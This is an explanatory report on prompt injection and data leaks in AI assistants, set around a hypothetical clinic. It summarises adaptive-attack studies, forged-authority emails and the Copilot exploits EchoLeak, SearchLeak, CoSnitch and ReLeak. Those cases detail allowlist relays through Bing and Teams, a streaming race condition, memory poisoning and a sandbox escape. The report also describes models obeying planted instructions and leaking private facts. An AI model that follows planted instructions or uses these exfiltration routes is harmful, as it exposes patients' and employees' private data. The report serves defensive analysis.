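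Most of the defences failed. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. One successful text was written to look like a company rule about logging calendar changes, which a filter can hardly flag without also flagging real company rules. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

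The attackers in this study had advantages that a stranger filling in an intake form would lack. After each attempt on a filter, the search program received the filter's verdict and confidence score, and it had plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues defend these conditions because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. A stranger might subscribe to the same product and practise on it before approaching the clinic. The high rates therefore describe what a determined attacker could achieve and overstate the danger from a casual one. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited extra layer because filters block unsophisticated attacks.

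### Whether the problem is unavoidable

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that a harder problem would remain even if better training eventually made models ignore planted commands. The paper applies the five parameters of contextual integrity to actions as well as disclosures, with the user's authorisation as the transmission principle. An attacker supplies a false value for one of these parameters that would make the action appropriate if it were true. For example, a forged quotation from the user gives a false sender, and an invented company policy gives a false authorisation.

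Suppose an intake form states that the physician has agreed to include an outside specialist in the follow-up appointment, and gives the specialist's email address. If this is true, the assistant should add the specialist to the event's guest list. If someone made it up, adding the guest leaks the appointment. Assume that the assistant sees identical information in both situations and cannot check the claim. It must then behave the same way in both. Let *p* be the probability that it adds the guest:

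- when the claim is false, the assistant makes an error with probability *p*, by carrying out the attack;
- when the claim is true, it makes an error with probability 1 − *p*, by blocking a legitimate request.

The two error rates add up to 1 for any *p*, so at least one is 50% or more. An assistant that complied 10% of the time would carry out 10% of these attacks and refuse 90% of the genuine requests. Training cannot reduce the total, because the assistant lacks the information to tell the attacks from the genuine requests.

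The proof is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two situations look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that they do not prove such a pair exists in every deployment, and that a trustworthy check would remove the ambiguity. At the clinic, for example, the receptionist could ask the physician. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that work for long periods without supervision, and the researchers expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy. A bounded assistant can often avoid the dilemma easily. The clinic could reject every guest proposed in a form and have staff add the few genuine ones by hand.

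The argument also doesn't explain the attacks on Gemini and Agentforce. Someone who asks whether Saturday is free has not authorised a written summary of their private meetings, whatever an invitation claims. It is hard to think of anything a stranger could truthfully write in a sales form that would entitle them to other customers' email addresses. A model with better judgement could have refused both requests without turning away a legitimate one. In both cases the model had the information it needed and still did the wrong thing, so better training could help.

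### How well current defences notice false authority

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested false claims of authority. They generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in only one clause, which said either that someone had already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply or merely that an automated reply would be fine. They then tested whether two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the versions apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 respectively.

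The test was deliberately hard because the filters saw only the email, not the user's request, and the emails contained none of the attack phrases that filters learn to recognise. The scores are therefore little evidence of how the filters handle cruder attacks. They do show that a filter that reads only the incoming text has almost no way to recognise an attack that consists of a plausible lie.

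The next test gave a model the email, a tool for sending replies and a user who had asked only for a summary, so the model should never have sent anything. The ordinary Llama model sent a reply in 54.0% of cases when the email claimed authority and in 49.8% when it did not. The false claim added only about four percentage points, and most of the errors came from the model's failure to respect the user's request. Meta SecAlign did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%, even though its developers had trained it to resist injection. The test's standing instructions to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first, probably raised all these rates.

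Attackers did far better when they could revise their emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write attacks against another copy of itself in 150 scenarios, with up to three separate runs of 15 rounds each. The original emails had worked in 0.67% of cases, but the revised ones worked in 96.7%. Most often, the attacking model invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it further down the email thread. The assistant had correctly identified the plain claim as a stranger's assertion, but it accepted the forged quotation as the user's own words. The same emails, without further changes, also succeeded against other models:

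- 63.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4;
- 89.3% against the older GPT-5.2;
- 92.6% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Ordinary software could catch many of these forgeries by checking them against the mail system's record of what the user sent. The 96.7% rate measures how an assistant performs without that check. It is strong evidence that a model should not decide on its own who authorised an action, but weaker evidence that this is impossible to determine.

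Telling the assistant which actions needed approval also helped. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email combined a permitted internal task with a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped doing so, and the rate for GPT-5.2 fell to 12%. These scenarios contained no deliberate attack, so the improvement may not carry over to emails that an attacker has tuned.

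### Attacks that stay close to the user's task

Many tests of prompt injection plant an instruction that has nothing to do with the user's request, such as one to advertise a product. A model can learn to reject these because they are out of place. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what they call near-target prompt injection, in which the attacker asks for something close to the right answer. In their example, a user wants a public announcement of a workshop based on some planning notes. Planted text could make the assistant announce the wrong starting time or include the organiser's private phone number, and the announcement would still look right to the user.

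The researchers started from existing tests with known correct answers. For each task, a language model wrote wrong or harmful variations of the correct answer, each with an instruction meant to produce it. Automated checks and human reviewers then assessed whether the variations were wrong or harmful. Every tested model faced the same three planted instructions per task. An attack counted as successful only if the model did not make the error when it did the task without planted text.

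The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The document tasks involved answering questions, summarising, and completing code. The agent tasks come from AgentDojo, where the model also uses tools.

| Model | Documents: unrelated goal | Documents: wrong answer | Documents: harmful result | Agent tasks: unrelated goal | Agent tasks: wrong result | Agent tasks: harmful result |
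|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |

The companies' models almost always rejected unrelated goals, so training has clearly helped. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed an unrelated goal on only 0.4% of document tasks, gave an attacker's wrong answer on a third of them. The models' ranking also depends on the attacker's goal. On documents, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted wrong answers best, while Claude Opus 5 was slightly better at resisting harmful results. A single success rate for "prompt injection" can therefore mislead a clinic choosing between products.

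Some of the wrong results were trivial. In one banking task, the attacker aimed to schedule a payment a day late. But a one-day error in a booking form could make a patient miss a scan, and the receptionist would have little reason to notice it at the approval prompt.

Gong and colleagues' method could overstate or understate the danger at the clinic. It could overstate the danger because the model that wrote the attacks knew the user's request and the correct answer, which an outsider would have to guess. That guess is fairly easy at a clinic, though, since staff mostly use intake forms to make bookings. Gong and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning off or set to low, and the same models might do better with more time to reason. In a human check of 150 "wrong" answers from the document tasks, 91.3% really were wrong, so a minority of the attacks counted as successful may have been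 harmless. The method could understate the danger because nobody adapted the attacks to any particular model, and Nasr and colleagues found that adaptation makes a large difference.

### What the usual tests leave out

Chang and colleagues looked for other gaps in testing. They describe an attack along nine dimensions, each with two possible values:

- whether the system treats the source as trusted;
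- whether the attack arrives in one piece or several;
- whether the user can see it;
- whether a person could understand it without decoding;
- whether it waits for a condition, such as a particular request;
- whether it changes what the assistant stores for later use;
- whether it concerns the same topic as the user's task;
- whether it changes which actions the assistant takes or only their content;
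- whether it lets the user's task finish correctly.

Each dimension affects which defences can work. A filter that reads each document separately can miss an attack split across two of them. If planted text gets into the assistant's memory, deleting the original document does not remove the stored copy, which the assistant may later treat as trusted.

The researchers applied these dimensions to nine collections of test attacks. Most of the attacks were visible, in plain language, in one piece and without conditions. Each pair of dimensions has four possible combinations of values, which makes 144 combinations in all. Nineteen of these appeared in none of the collections, and 15 of those 19 were among the 36 combinations that paired two of the rarer properties. A large collection can therefore give false comfort if it contains thousands of versions of much the same attack.

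To see whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office tasks so that each took effect only when a condition was met, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action. They ran the original and rewritten attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, alone and with various defences, and against Meta SecAlign. None of the original attacks succeeded. Seven of the rewritten ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defence, and seven succeeded against Meta SecAlign.

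Two filters each reduced the number of successful attacks to three. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, the assistant still completed 90% of users' tasks. With a small classifier based on the DeBERTa model, it completed only 40%. MELON, which runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls, let eight attacks through. It can miss an attack triggered by a particular request, because the second run leaves that request out. CaMeL, which enforces limits outside the model, let one attack through, but the assistant completed only 27.5% of the tasks.

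With only 40 cases, the difference between seven and eight successes is not meaningful, and the ranking of the defences could change in a larger test. The difference between the original and rewritten attacks is more informative, because a developer who ran only the original 40 would have seen a perfect score for every system, including the one with no added defence.

### Why a 1% success rate isn't low

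A patient who plants text in an intake form can try again by submitting another form. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The chance of success reaches 50% at 69 attempts. If better training cut the success rate to 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall to about 10%, but in 1,000 attempts it would still be about 63%.

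Real attempts are not fully independent. Gong and colleagues report success rates for one attempt and for three, which allows a rough check. On document tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the attacker's wrong answer in 15.9% of single attempts. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 40.5% of tasks, but the measured figure was 33.0%. For Claude Opus 5, the calculated figure is 21.1% and the measured figure was 19.2%. Successes cluster on certain tasks, so repeating an attack where the model resists it well raises the chance of success less than the simple formula suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed much more often than the formula predicts, as the adaptive attacks showed.

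The calculation also assumes that failed attacks have no consequences, but an assistant that reports suspicious text gives the clinic a chance to act before a later attempt succeeds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 4,300 attacks that people had written for an earlier contest. They asked two models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email that the attackers wanted. The ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of the attacks, but Meta SecAlign flagged only 54.6%, perhaps because it had been trained to ignore planted text without mentioning it.

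Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and an 89.8% chance of being flagged, and the clinic blocks the sender at the first flag. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.898), or about 1.1%, however many forms they plan to send. With SecAlign's rate of flagging, it is about 1.8%. Both figures are far below 63%, so responding quickly to warnings would protect this clinic more than making the model ten times as resistant. But blocking works only if the clinic can recognise the same attacker, and anyone can submit an intake form under a new name.

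## How data gets out of an assistant that cannot send messages

The clinic's assistant has no email tool and cannot browse the web, but the receptionist reads its answers in a web page. If that page can display pictures, a sentence planted in an intake form could get data out the way ForcedLeak did, by making the model add a picture whose address contains private data. The model only writes the address, and the receptionist's browser sends it to the attacker's server when trying to load the picture, even if the picture doesn't exist.

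The model makes no tool call in this attack, so the tool list and the approval prompt cannot stop it. The page that displays the answer is a third exit for the clinic's data, which raises the number of possible flows from four to six. A web address is too short to hold every intake form, but it can hold a patient's name and diagnosis or a six-digit login code.

Files and code can leak data in a similar way. A file can contain an address that a program contacts when it processes the file, and code can contact an address directly. Researchers have found all of these routes in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is a larger product than the clinic's assistant, but the earliest of these attacks needed only Copilot's ability to search and answer questions.

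### EchoLeak: an image in the answer

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found a chain of flaws in Copilot and reported it to Microsoft. The team named it EchoLeak and published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Only an organisation's own employees could use Copilot, and it could access only the organisation's own resources. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how a single email still let an outsider give Copilot instructions and receive data from it. Anyone could send the email, and the employee didn't have to open it.

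The attacker did need Copilot to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. Many retrieval systems convert each piece of text into a list of numbers and fetch the pieces whose numbers are closest to those of the question, so an email about one topic matches only a few questions. Ravia's team therefore wrote a long email with many sections, gave each a heading on a topic employees often ask about, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in every section. If a system splits long emails into pieces, many different questions could then retrieve a piece containing the instructions.

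The team also considered a subtler method, changing random characters in a text. This can leave the meaning clear to a language model while greatly changing the vector that a text encoder produces. In a test with one of OpenAI's encoders, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction. The encoder gave a higher score to two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. Altered copies could therefore match a wide range of questions. The team did not know which encoder Copilot used, so it kept to the simpler method, which worked.

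Once Copilot had retrieved the email, four safeguards could still have stopped or exposed the attack.

| Safeguard | What it was for | How the email got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Keeping planted instructions away from the model | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI assistant |
| Link removal | Deleting links to outside websites from the answer | The formatting notation has another way to write links and images, with the address on a separate line, which the software did not recognise |
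| Image allowlist | Preventing the browser from loading images from other websites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch content from any address it received |
| Source references | Showing the user which documents an answer drew on | The email asked its recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

The allowlist was a content security policy, the kind of browser rule that ForcedLeak also had to get past. Ravia's published list has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every address under a domain. The team searched the listed services for one that would pass a request on. A SharePoint service did this only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service required no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server then contacted the attacker's server with the private data in the address.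 The policy could not block this second request because it applied only to the browser.

The attack could reveal anything in the text the model was processing, including the earlier conversation and any files and emails Copilot had retrieved. The team knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not have to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The repair stopped the chain as a whole, but Ravia does not report which of the four safeguards Microsoft changed.

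Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* notes that researchers had already seen attacks on a dozen products that sent private data out in a web address. Many of these attacks relied on the user clicking a link. EchoLeak was more serious because the browser loaded the image automatically and the email got through several recommended defences in a product that large organisations use. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system.

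### What an LLM scope violation is

Ravia thinks "prompt injection" is too broad a term to help defenders and proposes a narrower one, "LLM scope violation". This occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an outsider sent an email instructing the model to find the most sensitive information in everything it was processing, which the model was allowed to access but the outsider was not. Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with higher privileges than the person who starts it, which makes the model a confused deputy.

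Ravia supports the narrower term with an example from older software. "Buffer overflow" covers several errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had a name for overflows in one area of memory, the stack, they could build a specific defence, a marker value whose change reveals an overflow. A name for scope violations might similarly help engineers design a check that compares where an instruction came from with the data it uses, and so would still work when the wording of the email looked innocent.

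Such a check would be hard to apply at the clinic. Suppose a patient asks in an intake form when the follow-up appointment is, and the receptionist asks the assistant to prepare an answer. The assistant has to look in an internal calendar because of something an outsider wrote, which is what the check would detect. This case differs from an attack because the user consented, but software can't easily tell how much the receptionist's short request was meant to cover. The term "scope violation" also describes only the first half of a leak, since the data still needs a way out. Aim sells a product that it says protects against scope violations, so it benefits if customers adopt the term, though that doesn't make the definition less useful.

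### SearchLeak: a safeguard that ran too late

A year after EchoLeak, Copilot again leaked data through an image. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, the victim had to click one link, which opened Copilot's enterprise search page. The link's address contained a search phrase, which Copilot treated as an instruction and followed as soon as the page opened. The attacker therefore didn't need to plant anything in the victim's mailbox. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, tools that block fraudulent links were unlikely to stop it.

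In the demonstration, the instruction was for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines can be sensitive because services often put login codes in them. Copilot could also search the victim's calendar, files and meeting notes.

Microsoft's software wrapped each answer in a code block so that the browser would show the instructions for displaying an image as plain text instead of loading the image. But it added the code block only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot's answers appear on the screen as it writes them, so the browser requested the image as soon as its address was complete, before the code block was added. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

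The image allowlist should still have blocked the request, but Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on it. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a web address the user supplies, and its servers fetch that picture. The victim's browser sent Bing the attacker's address with the email title inside it, and Bing's server sent the title to the attacker by requesting that address. Bing was already on the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025, when the Aim team used Teams instead.

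Varonis says the attack needed all three flaws: the search phrase that became an instruction, the late code block and the relay through Bing. Microsoft could therefore stop it by repairing any one of them. Varonis confirms that Microsoft patched SearchLeak but does not say which flaws it repaired. If Microsoft repaired only the search page, an attacker with a different way in could still use the other two flaws. Varonis advises companies to make output safe when the browser displays it, and to treat any allowed domain that fetches addresses for its users as a possible route for data to leave.

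Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). EchoLeak had scored 9.3.

### CoSnitch: reading a web page sends data too

A tool that reads web pages can also send data out. To read a page, the assistant must send the page's address to a server, and the model can write private data into that address. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which users can connect to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. The attack needed no image, so an image allowlist could not have stopped it.

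As with SearchLeak, the victim clicked a link containing an instruction for Copilot to search the connected accounts, add the results to a web address and summarise the page at that address. Copilot sent the request, and the attacker's server recorded it. In one test, Copilot retrieved the body of an email that contained a password. The researchers also encoded the data in base64, a standard text format, which can get it past a filter that looks for recognisable passwords. To a network monitor, the request looked like any other that Copilot might make to read a page for a user.

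The victim didn't have to press Enter, because an undocumented setting in the link ran the instruction when the page opened. Varonis researchers discovered the setting by asking Copilot why a link could not run an instruction automatically, then asking follow-up questions about the reasons. One of Copilot's answers included the setting's name and a claim that Microsoft had disabled it, but the setting still worked. Once the instruction had started, it ran to the end even if the victim closed the page immediately.

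Another flaw let an attacker change what Copilot remembered. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page that contained hidden instructions, it could follow them and save the attacker's text in its long-term memory, while still giving the user a normal summary. The saved text then became part of every later conversation, even after the user changed their password or signed out of every device. In a demonstration, the researchers made Copilot remember that a particular security flaw posed no risk. Varonis warns that stored instructions could also make Copilot forward its answers, so data could leak long after the user visited the page.

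Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft applied the patch on its servers, so users did not have to install anything. Varonis does not say whether Microsoft removed false memories that Copilot had already saved. A user who may have visited such a page would still need to check the list of memories and delete any false ones by hand.

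### ReLeak: images, generated files and code

On 3 December 2026 the team that discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel. Each began with an email that the victim did not have to open. When the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Each attack got the data out in a different way, as *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains.

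One attack used Bing to send out data hidden in an image's address. When the victim's browser loaded the image from Copilot's answer, Microsoft's servers passed that data to an outside server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click. By then, two published attacks had shown how an allowed Microsoft service could relay data from an image request, and one of them had used Bing. The fixes after those attacks had evidently not blocked every form of this route.

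In another attack, the planted instructions made Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in its address. Copilot saved the document in the organisation's own storage. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and this processing contacted the address in the link, which sent the data out. In the researchers' tests, this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document, so closing Copilot would not have stopped it.

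The clinic's assistant can't create documents, but it saves text in calendar events and booking forms. If the calendar service or the partner clinic's software automatically previews links, a web address in an event's description could have the same effect. The clinic would have to ask what those programs do with the text they receive, because the assistant's tool list doesn't show it.

The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs short Python programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. Microsoft tells customers that programs cannot send data out because the sandbox allows no network traffic in either direction. The Cato team got around the restriction and sent private data straight to an outside server, without needing an image, relay or background process.

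Organisations relied on Microsoft's statement. Team 400 (2026), an Australian consultancy, had used the sandbox's design in risk assessments for several clients and told its readers in July that the sandbox had no network access. Microsoft also creates a new sandbox for each session and destroys it afterwards, which prevents data from remaining there but doesn't stop a program from sending it out during the session.

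*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a sandbox escape separate from the Cato team's, in which a malicious document gave an attacker a live connection to the victim's Copilot conversation. The attacker could send a prompt, read the reply and decide what to ask next. This is much more powerful than an image address that carries one piece of data, because the attacker can explore a mailbox without knowing in advance what it contains.

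Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the handling of generated files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, all on its own servers. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Agent Builder can also use the code interpreter, but Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affected those agents.

### Why lists of permitted destinations fail

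An image allowlist is a sensible precaution because, without one, an attacker could point the image to their own server. The attacks got around the allowlists for several reasons, and making the lists longer or shorter would not fix them all.

In ForcedLeak, the researchers had to buy an expired domain that was still on the allowlist. In the SharePoint version of EchoLeak, an attacker could skip this step because Copilot's allowlist accepted every site under SharePoint's domain, including the attacker's own. Every Microsoft customer can have a SharePoint site. A company can't easily remove SharePoint's domain from the allowlist, because it keeps its own files in SharePoint.

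Relays are harder to find because the service belongs to a trusted company and works as intended. A search engine has to fetch a picture to find similar ones. Someone reviewing the list would recognise Bing as a Microsoft service and might well approve it. To notice the problem, the reviewer would need to know every feature at every address on the list, and to check again whenever a service added one. Copilot's 2025 list had 11 entries that covered entire domains, which makes this a very large job.

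A strict list may also cover only one kind of request. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another flaw in Copilot, in which a page requested a font instead of an image. The list for fonts was more permissive, so the request could go directly to the researcher's server. Even strict lists for every type of material would apply only to requests from the browser. They would not cover requests made by Microsoft's servers when Copilot fetches a page, by a program that processes files in the background or by code that runs in a sandbox.

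The clinic could avoid most of this trouble by showing the assistant's answers as plain text, without images or active links. Receptionists would lose little, since they mostly need names and appointment times. Copilot's customers would lose more, because they expect charts, formatted documents and links to sources.

### Microsoft's patching record

Microsoft fixed all of these flaws, but some fixes took months. The table shows when the researchers reported each flaw and when Microsoft fixed it.

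| Flaw | What the victim did | Reported | Repaired | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked an ordinary question | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | Up to about 5 months |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Not given by Varonis | By 15 June 2026 | Unknown |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Clicked a link | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Asked an ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
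| ReLeak, generated files | Asked an ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, image through Bing | Asked an ordinary question | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

The ReLeak times are ranges because the team sent its three reports over about three weeks. The image route took longest to fix, although it resembled one that Varonis had published in June. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter first. That flaw contradicted a specific promise in its documentation, and Microsoft raised its severity score from 7.4 to 8.6, according to Antipov. The scores for the other two ReLeak flaws were not yet public in early December.

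The record looks fairly good for customers. The researchers reported the flaws privately and published them after Microsoft fixed them. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, a repair protects all customers at once, without their having to install an update. No customer is known to have lost data through any of these attacks. Microsoft confirmed this for EchoLeak, Varonis saw no sign that anyone exploited CoSnitch, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) says there were no reports of active attacks using SearchLeak. The Cato team knows of no victims of ReLeak.

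This evidence is reassuring, but customers can do little to check it. In several of the attacks, the private data reached the attacker through a Microsoft service, so a company monitoring its own network would have seen only normal traffic to Microsoft. Microsoft is in the best position to look for earlier attacks, and the absence of reports from anyone else is weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that victims could notice. Central repair also has a drawback. During the eight months before Microsoft patched CoSnitch, users could have disconnected their accounts or avoided suspicious links, but they had no reason to because they didn't know about the flaw.

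The Cato team is much more critical. A year after EchoLeak, it concluded that "too little progress has been made", as Faisal reports. It said Copilot still could not reliably tell instructions from untrusted content, and that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop any of the three attacks. Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about Microsoft's defences, but the details support much of its criticism. In 2026, an attacker could still use an unopened email to take control of Copilot, and an image to carry data out through a Microsoft service.

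The number of published flaws is weaker evidence that Copilot has become less safe, because researchers now look much harder for such flaws, with help from AI. The Cato team used AI agents to write tests, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. With better tools, researchers would find more flaws even if a product's security were slowly improving. Copilot had also gained features since EchoLeak, and two of the three ReLeak attacks used its ability to create files and run code. Microsoft may have been fixing old flaws while adding features that introduced new ones.

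The repeated use of image relays is harder to excuse because it didn't depend on a new feature. EchoLeak had already shown that an allowed service could pass data to an outsider, and Microsoft owned the services on its list that did so. Microsoft could have checked every service on that list for the same behaviour in 2025. If it did, it missed Bing's image search, which carried data out in SearchLeak a year later.

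## How assistants disclose too much or act wrongly with no attacker

The clinic's assistant can disclose too much even without an attacker, through the same flows an attacker could exploit. Suppose a receptionist asks it to book a knee scan at a partner clinic. The assistant reads the patient's intake form and fills in the partner's booking form, and the clinic has permitted these steps. The harm comes from including a fact that the partner should not have. Under contextual integrity, this breaks the norm for that flow, even if the partner is entitled to other facts about the patient.

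### One booking form, field by field

Suppose the scan is an MRI. The patient wrote on the intake form that they hurt a knee in a fall after an evening of drinking, take an antidepressant and see a therapist on Thursdays. They also gave two phone numbers and asked staff to use only the mobile. The partner clinic's booking form has eight fields.

| Field | Appropriate entry | Entry that would cause harm |
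|---|---|---|
| Name and date of birth | Both, to identify the patient | Those of another patient with the same surname |
| Phone number | The mobile number | The home number, which a relative may answer |
| Part to be scanned | Right knee | Left knee |
| Reason for the scan | Pain since a fall three weeks ago | The same, with the evening's drinking |
| Implants or metal in the body | None | A full list of past operations |
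| Medication that affects the scan | None | The antidepressant |
| Available times | Any weekday except Thursday | "Not Thursdays, because of therapy" |
| Other remarks | Left blank | A summary of the intake form |

Several of the harmful entries are accurate and relevant to the field. The patient takes an antidepressant, and therapy explains their Thursday availability. A filter that searches for medical terms might catch the antidepressant, but it would let the home number through because a phone field should contain a phone number. The assistant also needs to reword the reason for the scan and the available times, since copying either answer whole or leaving it out would be wrong.

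Sending as little as possible can also cause harm. If the patient had a pacemaker and the assistant didn't mention it, the scan could injure them. The assistant has to send some facts and withhold others from the same page.

Scheduling raises the same problem. The physician's calendar may show the physician's own hospital appointment on Tuesday afternoon. A patient who asks for that time needs to know that it is taken, but not why. An assistant trying to be courteous may also give the reason.

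### How often assistants disclose too much

Researchers first tested language models against contextual integrity by asking them whether a given disclosure would be appropriate. In 2024, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* applied the theory to assistants that fill in forms for a user. Later tests let the model act, because a model that can recognise an improper disclosure may still make one. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes one such test, AgentCIBench, in which agents must work across several applications, share what the task needs and withhold the rest.

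Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, built a test close to the clinic's situation. They turned 389 of 493 written scenarios from an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, into tasks on working software, including an email server, team chat and a calendar. The records were fictional. The agent had to search for them itself, so it often found the facts it needed and the facts it should protect in the same message. Earlier tests usually gave the model a ready-made history of what an agent had read.

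Each scenario came with a list of sensitive facts, usually about two. Three language models checked the agent's final action, such as an email or a post, for these facts. Wang and Zhang counted a leak if at least two of the models found at least one. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a leak.

| Model | No added protection | Privacy instruction | Audit: identifiers | Audit: necessity | Audit: contextual integrity |
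|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4 | 27.1 | 23.7 | 20.5 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8 | 53.9 | 31.4 | 22.4 | 19.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54.8 | 52.1 | 28.8 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-Flash-2.5 | 40.3 | 37.6 | 23.5 | 18.7 | 18.1 |
| All five | 46.8 | 43.0 | 26.5 | 19.7 | 17.8 |

Without added protection, the agents leaked something in nearly half of the tasks. A general instruction to be careful with private information lowered the average by less than four percentage points. That is a small improvement from what is probably the most common precaution, since anyone can add a sentence to an assistant's standing instructions.

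The audits worked much better. A second model, GPT-5.4, listed the information the agent had read, with the five parameters of contextual integrity for each possible flow. Before the agent sent anything, this auditor let each fact through, replaced it with a more general description or blocked it. Wang and Zhang tried three criteria for this choice: whether the fact disclosed identifying information about someone other than the user, whether the task needed it, and whether the whole flow was appropriate.

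The criterion based on identifiers did worst, perhaps because whether information identifies someone does not determine whether it should be shared. On the booking form, the partner clinic needs the patient's name, but the remark about Thursdays should stay out even though it identifies nobody. Judging necessity did almost as well as judging the whole flow. This helps clinics, because their staff can more easily say what a booking needs than write down all the norms of medical privacy.

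The best audit, the contextual-integrity one, barely reduced usefulness. The judges also scored how well each action did the job, from 0 to 3, and the average fell from 2.60 without protection to 2.59 with the audit. But the agents still leaked in more than one task in six.

These percentages do not apply to an assistant's ordinary working day, because every scenario involved sensitive information, while many office requests, such as finding a free meeting room, do not. Newer models may also do better than these five. The scenarios are realistic for the clinic, though, because an intake form nearly always combines facts needed for the booking with facts that should stay on the form.

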